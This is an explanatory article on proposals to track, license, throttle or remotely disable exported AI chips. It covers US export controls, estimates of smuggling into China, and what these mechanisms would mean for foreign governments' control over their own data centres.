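# Remote disablement of AI chips and the sovereignty of foreign buyers

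## AI chips, export controls and what a seller still controls after the sale

Remote disablement of an AI chip means any way for someone other than the owner to throttle, lock or stop the chip after its sale. AI chips are processors built to train and run AI models in data centres, such as the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Some researchers and legislators in the United States want exported chips to report their location, and some proposals would also make chips stop working if unauthorised users obtain them. Their main reason is the smuggling of American chips into China. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, meaning a mechanism that stops a chip on command. The Chip Security Act, the main US bill on the subject, would require mechanisms to detect diverted chips but not to disable them. The possibility of remote disablement still matters to governments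 in Europe, the Gulf and India, which rely on American chips for data centres that they increasingly treat as national infrastructure.

### Who designs the chips and who buys them

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips. Four are American (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one, Huawei, is Chinese. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, compares the companies' output in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

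In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Together, the four American designers supplied about 97 percent of the total. That share is probably a little high, since it leaves out smaller designers, several of them Chinese, and covers one quarter's shipments rather than all the chips in use. Even so, a government that wants a large AI data centre soon will almost certainly have to use American-designed chips.

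Factories in Asia, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, make most of the chips that American designers sell abroad, and other firms then build them into servers. A chip sold to a foreign buyer may therefore never enter the United States.

American companies are also the largest buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Everyone else shares the remaining quarter or so, including every government and company in Europe, the Gulf and India that owns its chips.

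Remote disablement would make a difference where the foreign buyer owns the hardware, because a cloud company that owns the machines can already cut off a customer by closing an account, with no mechanism in the chip. Google, for example, is investing $15 billion in India, Quartz reports, and Amazon's cloud business $5 billion in Thailand. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, won preliminary approval in May 2025 to buy 18,000 Nvidia chips and expected to buy several hundred thousand over the following five years. In France, the AI company Mistral is building a large data-centre campus in partnership with Nvidia.

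Many governments pay for AI data centres because they want computing under their own control. Only 34 countries host any public AI computing, according to Oxford Internet Institute research cited by Deloitte, and most of those rely on chips or cloud services from a few foreign suppliers. Nvidia predicted $20 billion of sales to "sovereign" data centres in 2025.

### How US rules follow a chip abroad

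An export control forbids the sale of certain goods to certain buyers without government permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence and can attach conditions to it. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began in January 2026 to consider licences for some chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal. One condition published in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive. Another affects how the buyer runs its data centre, by requiring the company that receives the chips to screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over the internet.

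An American item stays under US export rules wherever it is, as BIS's *Reexports and exports from abroad* explains. Chips from a Taiwanese factory usually come under the same rules through the foreign direct product rule, which BIS's *Part 734* sets out. This rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. For advanced AI chips, the rule applies to any destination. An advanced chip designed by a European or Indian company could therefore also fall under US jurisdiction if such a plant made it.

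Whether exporting a chip covered by the rules requires a licence depends on the chip, the country, the recipient and the use. The same tests apply again whenever the chip changes hands. If a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur sells its chips to a firm in Jakarta, the sale is a re-export, while a sale to another firm in Kuala Lumpur is an in-country transfer. Both can require permission from the US government, even if no American takes part. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that BIS also requires a licence for sales to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself operates.

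The rules for partners have also changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration divided the world into three groups: the United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, countries such as China and Russia remained barred, and everyone else faced caps. The capped group included Poland, Switzerland and Israel, while Germany was exempt (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but did not formally remove most of it until 19 November 2026. On the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. It also restored earlier requirements for groups of countries that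 include the Gulf states.

The November rule applies to the use of chips as well as their sale. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they are not allowed to import. A data centre now needs a licence for its chips if it provides more than the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The requirement also covers certain changes of use after the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". BIS relies on this threat because it has no means of stopping chips that are already installed. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about existing arrangements with Chinese customers contestable.

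The US government has limited physical reach over chips abroad. Officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may check where a chip has gone, but under BIS regulations they act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible. In practice, an inspection needs the host's cooperation. Remote disablement would let Washington physically enforce its legal claim over a chip without that cooperation.

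Under section 734.19(b) of the regulations, a software key that allows a customer to use hardware, or renews the right to use it, needs the same authorisation as the hardware. If the government imposes a licence requirement after the sale, for instance by adding the customer to its list of restricted entities, every later key is subject to that requirement. Ordinary AI chips do not need such a key to run, but if a future chip needed periodic renewals, BIS could probably block those renewals through a routine listing decision, without a new law.

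### Smuggling and the case for tracking

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained about middlemen in third countries and about Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

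AI chips come from factories abroad, so American officers have little chance to intercept smuggled ones. A chip may also pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and smugglers have a chance to divert it at each step. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described both problems in an October 2026 interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

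The interview's introduction says over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, citing only "one estimate". Two published figures are close to that number but measure different things. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 466,000 chips, while an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, or about 378,000 chips. Epoch AI's comparison also includes an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

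| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Number of sellers in China, multiplied by volume per seller |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | The CNAS figure, projected into 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) | Alleged diversions, scaled up for undetected cases, blended with a count of sellers |

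Estimates of chip smuggling to China rest on evidence that is thin in places. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI instead used indictments and press investigations that allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up about nine-tenths of that total. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. In the other, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could account for the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

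Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling has gone undetected. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. That is one big reason the final range is so wide. Another is that nobody knows how many sellers operate in China or how much each one sells. The three estimates only partly confirm one another, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for the seller half of its model. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such a gap can have other causes, but it is consistent with large-scale smuggling. The exact total remains unknown, but it is hard to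 dispute that smugglers have moved at least tens of thousands of chips.

BIS looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and occasional visits. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would add leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading them. A location report does not stop a chip from working, and by the time an investigator reads it, the chip may be in use in a Chinese data centre, beyond the reach of any American court. Disablement appeals to some people because a chip that stops working is worth little to a smuggler. But nobody knows at the time of sale which chips will be diverted, so the mechanism would have to be built into honest buyers' chips as well.

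### What an ordinary buyer already depends on

A buyer who pays in full for a chip with no tracking and no switch still needs its maker for years afterwards.

The owner's deepest dependency on the maker is firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and runs its basic functions. The maker computes a short digital fingerprint of the finished firmware and signs it with a secret key. The chip carries the matching public key, or a fingerprint of that key, from the factory. At start-up it checks the signature and will not run firmware that fails the check. This protects the owner from attackers who might plant malicious code, but it also prevents the owner from running replacement firmware written in-house or by another company. The maker, meanwhile, can issue a new version at any time. Signing does not by itself let the maker disable the chip, and the owner can normally refuse an update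 and keep running the old version. However, whoever holds the signing key could issue firmware that includes a way to disable the chip.

Remote attestation builds on the same cryptography. It lets a distant party check whether a chip is genuine and which firmware it is running. The chip holds its own secret key, which the maker vouches for with a certificate. The distant party sends the chip a random number, which prevents anyone from replaying an old answer, and the chip signs it together with a fingerprint of its firmware. The distant party then compares the fingerprint with the maker's published values. Banks and hospitals can use attestation to check a rented machine for tampering before they send it confidential data. The chip's buyer relies on the maker's certificates. If the maker withdrew them, the chip could still calculate, but outsiders would have no reason to trust its answers.

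Other dependencies are more familiar:

- Drivers are the programs through which a computer's operating system uses the chip. An old driver keeps working with old software, but new AI software may require a newer one.
- Security fixes close holes that researchers and attackers discover after the sale. Without them a data centre still runs, at growing risk.
- Spare parts and repairs matter because chips, memory and network equipment fail. A large installation without replacements gradually shrinks.
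- The next generation of chips matters most to a buyer that wants to keep up with competitors, since each generation is much faster than the last.

US export rules apply to some of these more than others. Replacement chips and new models fall under the same controls as the original purchase. The rules generally do not cover software that its maker has published for anyone to download, so the US government may have less legal control over a public driver than over replacement chips, though the maker can stop publishing the driver at any time.

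If the maker withheld all of this, most of the chips already installed would still be running a month later, whereas a remote switch could stop them the same day. Any government that buys the chips therefore has to consider which of its existing dependencies a switch would add to, and whether it could accept the added dependence.

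## How a chip could be throttled, locked or switched off from a distance

A supplier can disable a chip remotely in five main ways. It can send the chip a command to stop, let a licence the chip needs run out, tie the chip to a permitted area, slow it down, or withdraw the signed updates and certificates that support it. These methods expose a buyer to different risks. For example, disconnecting a chip from the internet protects it against a stop command but does not keep its licence from running out.

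Engineers call a design fail-open if the chip keeps working after it loses contact with whoever controls it, and fail-closed if it stops. A smuggler would cut the connection on purpose, so people who want to stop smuggling tend to favour fail-closed designs. But these designs would also stop an honest buyer's chips if a damaged cable, a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy cut the connection.

| Design | Who acts | Does the chip need a network? | Effect of losing contact |
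|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command (kill switch) | The holder of a secret key sends a signed command | Yes, to receive the command | The chip keeps running (fail-open) |
| Offline licensing | The issuer stops renewing, and the chip stops itself | No, since a licence can arrive on a storage device | The chip runs until its licence expires, then stops or slows (fail-closed) |
| Geofencing | The chip itself, or an authority that checks its location | Usually | Either, depending on the rule |
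| Throttling | Whoever controls the trigger | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger |
| Withdrawal of updates or certificates | The maker stops supplying them | Only to receive them | The chip keeps running, with growing drawbacks (fail-open) |

### Stop commands, geofences and throttles

A chip with a kill switch would carry a public key and stop working when it received a command signed with the matching secret key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Smugglers who knew about the switch would keep their chips that way. A kill switch would work better against an ordinary data centre, which needs its connections to serve customers.

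A geofenced chip stops or slows outside a permitted area. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, describes a chip that would time signals from several landmarks to work out where it is. The expected accuracy is tens to hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country. If the chip had moved somewhere unauthorised, it would deactivate itself or limit what it can do. Alternatively, an outside authority could establish the location and decide how to respond, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes.

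A geofenced chip that stops only when it detects that it is in a forbidden country will keep running if it is disconnected and cannot determine its location, whereas one that must show it is in a permitted country in order to run will stop. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes the stricter rule, under which governments would require new chips to prove their location in order to function. This would prevent buyers from evading the restriction by disconnecting their chips, but it could also disable chips owned by honest buyers. Slow network connections make a location estimate less certain, and O'Gara and colleagues note that regulators who cannot rule out a restricted location could assume that the chip is there. A data centre close to the border of a restricted country might then have its chips disabled because of a congested network connection.

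Throttling slows a chip down and can accompany any of these triggers. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and colleagues tested throttling in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. They restricted parts of the memory system, such as the cache, a small, fast store that the chip uses constantly. Cutting a single resource to an eighth of normal reduced performance on some AI tasks by up to 80 percent. The slowdown took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles of being triggered, far less than a thousandth of a second.

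The throttle could also target one stage of a model's work. A language model first processes the user's text and then generates its answer piece by piece. In the simulation, shrinking the cache slowed the first stage by up to 80 percent and barely affected the second, while delaying the cache's responses did the reverse. The researchers want to restrain AI models that behave dangerously, and they consider full shutdown too blunt because it also stops harmless work. But their throttle could respond to a signed message from an outside authority, and the same hardware could also enforce an export rule.

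A buyer might find a mild throttle harder to recognise than a shutdown. Ma, Forzani and colleagues keep their controls out of reach of any software on the machine, so that neither an AI model nor an unauthorised person can override them. The owner's software could not read the settings either, so an operator whose chips ran 20 percent slow would have to work out whether the cause was a throttle, poor cooling or badly written code.

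Withdrawing updates or certificates is the mildest of the five methods, since existing chips keep working without them, but a small design change would make it much harsher. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module that would block a chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date, in order to make users install security fixes. A maker could probably use such a module to stop a chip by declaring its firmware out of date and withholding the replacement.

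### How offline licensing works

In January 2024, after the US Commerce Department had asked for technical ideas to support its export controls, two reports developed the idea of licensing chips after their sale. CNAS proposed an "operating licence" that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed nearly the same scheme under the name "offline licensing". Neither report covered the engineering in much detail. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then worked out a minimal version that a firmware update could add to existing chips.

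A licence in this design is a small file with a digital signature. It goes through six steps:

1. The owner collects the ID number of each chip and sends the numbers to a regulator, through a website or even by email. The regulator may also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a licence for each chip. The licence contains the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of work. The regulator signs it with a secret key.
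3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip needs no internet connection for this, so the scheme also works in data centres that keep their machines offline for security.
4. When the chip starts up, its firmware looks for a licence with the right chip ID, a licence number higher than any it has used before, and a genuine signature. Without one, the chip does no calculations.
5. The chip records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip works.
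6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If the owner has stored one, work resumes. Otherwise the chip waits.

The meter could count almost anything that tracks use, including energy, data transfers or arithmetic operations. Petrie chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. The sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre chip.

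Designers also have to decide what an expired chip does. In Petrie's design, it stops completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes RAND's variant, in which the chip falls to 1 percent of its computing performance. The owner could still run diagnostics or rescue some data, but do hardly any commercial work.

Petrie's design needs three hardware features, all fairly common:

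- Firmware verification, the signature check at start-up, stops an owner from installing a version that ignores licences.
- Rollback protection prevents a return to older firmware, which would carry a valid signature but lack the licence check. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only go up.
- Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power and is hard for the owner to alter. It stores the chip's ID and a record of the licences already used, so that nobody can use the same licence twice.

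Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that it has all three. Petrie could not establish how much secure memory is free. There may be room for only tens or hundreds of single-use entries, which would limit the number of licences a chip could accept in its lifetime. Over five years, a chip would need 60 licences if they were issued monthly and more than 1,800 if they were issued daily. Restarts use up licences too, because the chip loses any unused allowance when its power goes off. A chip without enough secure memory could instead request fresh permission at every start, which would make its owner even more dependent on a prompt reply.

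All these mechanisms are open to physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches*, a later paper by Petrie from 2025, proposes a design meant mainly to resist such attacks. Each new chip would contain thousands of tiny security circuits, each controlling a small but essential function, such as routing data. Ten thousand of them would take up about half a percent of the area of a chip like the H100. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of these circuits without damaging the chip.

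The newer design would also tie the owner more closely to the issuer. Whenever the power comes on, each circuit starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number. In the main version of the design, only a licence made for that number will work, so an owner cannot stockpile licences for use after a power cut. The exchange also sends roughly 10 kilobytes of data out of the data centre, which Petrie acknowledges could worry operators who isolate their machines to prevent leaks.

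### What a buyer with 10,000 chips would face

Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to that of an H100. On average the company uses 40 percent of that capacity. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the allowance each chip needs for a month is:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²¹ operations

The whole data centre needs about 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is the amount of training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

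If the issuer refuses to renew, the outcome depends partly on the expiry dates. If all the licences expire together, the data centre works normally until day 30, then stops or, in RAND's variant, does the work of 100 chips instead of 10,000. If the issuer has spread the dates evenly over the month, about 333 chips drop out each day. A service that answers users' questions could shrink gradually, since its servers work largely independently. A training run that needed all 10,000 chips at once would stop on the first day, unless the operator could rearrange it to use fewer.

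The company could make its allowance last longer by using its chips less. At 20 percent use, a licence for 10²¹ operations would last 60 days, enough to keep essential services going while it negotiated. This works only if the meter counts operations. If it counted clock cycles, as Petrie's does, an idle chip that was switched on would probably keep using up its allowance, and switching it off would forfeit the rest.

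A delay could be expensive even if the issuer eventually granted the licences. In three days without them, the company would lose 720,000 chip-hours, worth about $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, before any compensation to customers. The company might also be unable to tell whether a backlog of applications or a political decision had caused the delay.

Accidents could also stop chips from running. Under the 2024 firmware design, a power failure on day 10 would wipe out 20 days of unused allowance on every chip, but a spare licence in each chip's memory would let the data centre restart at once. Under the 2025 hardware design, spares would not help, and the whole site would have to wait for new licences after every power failure. To guard against network failures, Petrie proposes making licences last for days and planning emergency routes for delivering them, such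 as satellite links or the physical transport of storage devices. If every copy of the signing keys were destroyed, the chips would never run again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. A flaw in the security circuits could also stop chips with valid licences.

### Why a lapsing licence is the hardest case for a buyer

A kill switch works only if someone decides to send a command and the chips receive it. The buyer can block the command by disconnecting the chips, and may be able to prove afterwards who sent it. A licence that expires unless renewed disables the chips if the supplier does nothing. It expires whether the supplier refuses to renew it, delays, goes bankrupt or loses the key, and disconnecting the chips doesn't prevent this. A government may also find it politically easier to leave a licence application unanswered than to order the shutdown of an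 ally's data centre.

Licences do have one advantage over a kill switch. They expire on a schedule, so the buyer has time to move important work elsewhere, protest or look for other suppliers, whereas a stop command could arrive without warning. That time ranges from months with a one-year licence to almost none with a one-day licence.

A longer licence also helps smugglers. If someone steals a chip the day after its owner loads a 30-day licence, the thief can use it for up to 30 days. A one-year licence would give the thief a large part of the chip's useful life. Stored licences raise the same problem. Petrie recognises that owners might save them up to get through a halt in approvals, and suggests that regulators could demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing more. Such a reserve would be one of the best protections for a foreign government worried about being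 cut off, but a regulator concerned about smuggling or dangerous AI would want to prevent it.

The choice of issuer does not remove the dependence either. Petrie thinks chip makers should probably not decide on licences, because fear of bad publicity might make them reluctant to refuse. A buyer might see that reluctance as a safeguard. Several regulators could also share the signing power, but this would protect a buyer only if the rules for sharing it were written to protect buyers.

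### What engineers could build, and when

No published source describes a working AI chip with any of the off-switches or licences discussed here, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch. But many of the components exist. Data-centre chips such as the H100 already check that firmware is signed, prevent a return to older versions and prove their identity to outsiders. They also record the number of operations and other measures of use, and graphics processors normally have circuits that adjust their speed. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products, which shows that a maker can limit what buyers do with a chip. Petrie expects a licence check to be simpler than those restrictions, because the chip would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

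Intel has come closest to selling a licensed chip. Its On Demand programme required customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of its processors. The early papers on offline licensing cite the programme as a precedent, though it is an imperfect one because it did not cover the whole chip. The programme appears to have failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*, Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website.

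Estimates for AI chips vary with the design and with what the researchers assume:

| What it would take | Examples | Published estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Existing features | Signed firmware, rollback protection, proof of identity, usage counters | Already on some chips |
| New firmware | Operating licences on current chips | Within a year at best (Petrie, 2024), or 1–3 years (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) |
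| New hardware | Security circuits throughout the chip, stronger protection against tampering | 18 months to 4 years of development (CNAS, 2024), then about 4 more years for wide use |

The firmware estimates are optimistic. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and have low confidence in most of their figures. They also think it very unlikely that licences on current chips would hold up against a state, although security cameras and similar measures could help. Ansari (April 2026) takes the more cautious view where sources disagree, and classes both hardware off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically speculative,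 because many states would refuse to give a foreign power that kind of control.

Weak security matters less if the target is an ordinary company rather than a smuggler. A bank or a national research centre is unlikely to hack its own chips, since it could lose its warranty and future supplies, and might be prosecuted. A firmware licence that a hostile state could break within months might therefore still give the issuer considerable power over law-abiding buyers.

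Since 2024 the proposals have multiplied, but the hardware has changed little. Their aims have widened from export controls to international agreements that would limit or halt the development of advanced AI. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include offline licensing in a plan for a worldwide "pause button", with hardware that could shut down large clusters remotely or automatically. They concede that some of these mechanisms are not ready. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include kill switches, three include firmware-based licensing, and only one, Scher and Thiergart's, includes both. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and explicitly leaves out objections based on sovereignty.

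Chips already installed would be hard to bring under such a scheme. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that current hardware has no licensing or location checks, and that nobody can add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware. Even then, the owner would normally have to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to do so, or make it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. New chips avoid this problem because the maker could load the licensing firmware at the factory and set the rollback protection so that the buyer could never remove it.

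## How location reporting works and what power it gives

A chip that only reports its location gives someone outside the data centre evidence of roughly where it is. It needs no off-switch or licence, and it keeps working whatever the evidence shows. A foreign buyer may still object, because people in another country decide what to do with the information.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server in a known place, which engineers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. As in remote attestation, the chip signs the number and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The signal had to travel both ways, which sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

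greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a landmark within 1 millisecond is at most 150 km away. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit drops to about 100 km. A chip 6,000 km away needs at least 40 milliseconds to reply, or at least 60 over fibre.

Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables rarely run straight, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. If the signal went through fibre, every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius of the circle in which the chip could be. In one set of measurements, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) placed a recent Nvidia chip within 79 km in a region with many landmarks. It placed an older chip only within 298 km because the nearest landmark was farther away.

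Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be where all the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues describe another approach that uses past measurements to find the most likely location. This can be more precise, but it may be wrong if network traffic has changed since those measurements.

The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km over fibre, which rules out China, roughly 2,000 km away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the area where the chip could be includes a large part of China, but the chip could still be in Singapore with a poor connection.

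Determined smugglers could fake a chip's location in other ways. Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed the method for AI chips in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which warns that an attacker could use dark fibre (unused cable) as a private fast line. Dark fibre does not break the physical limit, but it could fool a server that assumes ordinary internet speeds. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its timings, or extract a chip's secret key and use it in another machine at the approved site. Brass and Aarne think a central register of chips would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state attackers.

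The method can work without revealing a chip's position to a foreign server. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that times the signals itself, stays anonymous to the landmark, and proves only that it is in an allowed area. A foreign government would probably find this version easier to accept, but the device would need stronger protection against tampering than today's chips have.

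### CSET's findings on accuracy and cost

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares five ways of locating chips: physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes pings and satellite positioning. The researchers looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security. Brass and Aarne note that equipment costing about $200 can fake a satellite positioning signal. Satellite positioning also may not work inside a data centre.

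The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This comparison does not show how many smuggled chips either method would miss. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that running a worldwide network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, the higher annual figure equals the price of 500 chips. These estimates come from the researchers who proposed the method, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with the sales involved.

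Accuracy is a bigger problem, because the method can locate a chip only to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That figure is CSET's, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites a Tech Times account of the study. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back over fibre, so one slow router could spoil the result. Even at its best, the method could not reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, although moving a chip between them is a re-export under US rules.

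A ping also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia uses chips that are where they should be, so location checks do little to enforce the American restrictions of November 2026 on such rentals. The checks also don't work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse. If smugglers divert it before it reaches a data centre, the only sign would be that it never started reporting, and investigators would notice this only if somebody kept a list of the chips to expect.

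### Inspections, written statements and isolated data centres

Some data centres have no internet connection, often because they handle military or other secret work, so an outside landmark cannot ping their chips. The Chip Security Act as drafted would also accept inspections of the facility or attestations from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation here is the operator's own statement of where its chips are, unlike the cryptographic attestation that a chip performs.

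For an on-site inspection, the operator first supplies a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. The inspectors check a random sample of chips against the list and photograph what they find. This works without a network, but the operator must let outsiders into the building, and inspectors can be fooled. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a facility with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the machines run and asking a working chip for cryptographic proof of its identity. An inspector could probably do this inside an isolated data centre with a portable device.

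Video inspections are cheaper, but the operator could show a synthetic feed. The auditor can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. An isolated data centre would have to allow a live camera link, which its security rules may forbid.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The owner would not need a network connection or have to admit inspectors. But a government that worries about American tampering might well refuse to use a chip again after it had been in a US embassy.

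A written statement is the least intrusive method and works for any data centre, including those that are offline. Its value depends on the operator's honesty. A national laboratory or a large bank has a reputation and future supplies to protect, whereas a front company set up by smugglers can simply lie. The choice of method is difficult for the isolated data centres of foreign governments, because an inspection would give an American regulator the most convincing evidence but is also what a defence ministry would most want to avoid.

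### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia already offers software that can help locate chips. It announced the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves. A small program on each server collects data on the chips' use, temperature, power consumption and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia says the program can only read data and cannot change how a chip works. The source code is public so that customers can check what the program collects.

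The software also uses remote attestation to check, daily or on demand, that chips are genuine and run the right firmware. Nvidia supports this check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100 and the rest of the older Hopper generation.

Passing the check shows that a chip is genuine and has the right firmware, but not where it is. To locate the chip, Fleet Intelligence uses other server data and the time messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The dashboard also groups machines by data centre or country, but NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows that customers assign machines to these groups themselves. Relying on these group labels alone would therefore mean trusting the operator.

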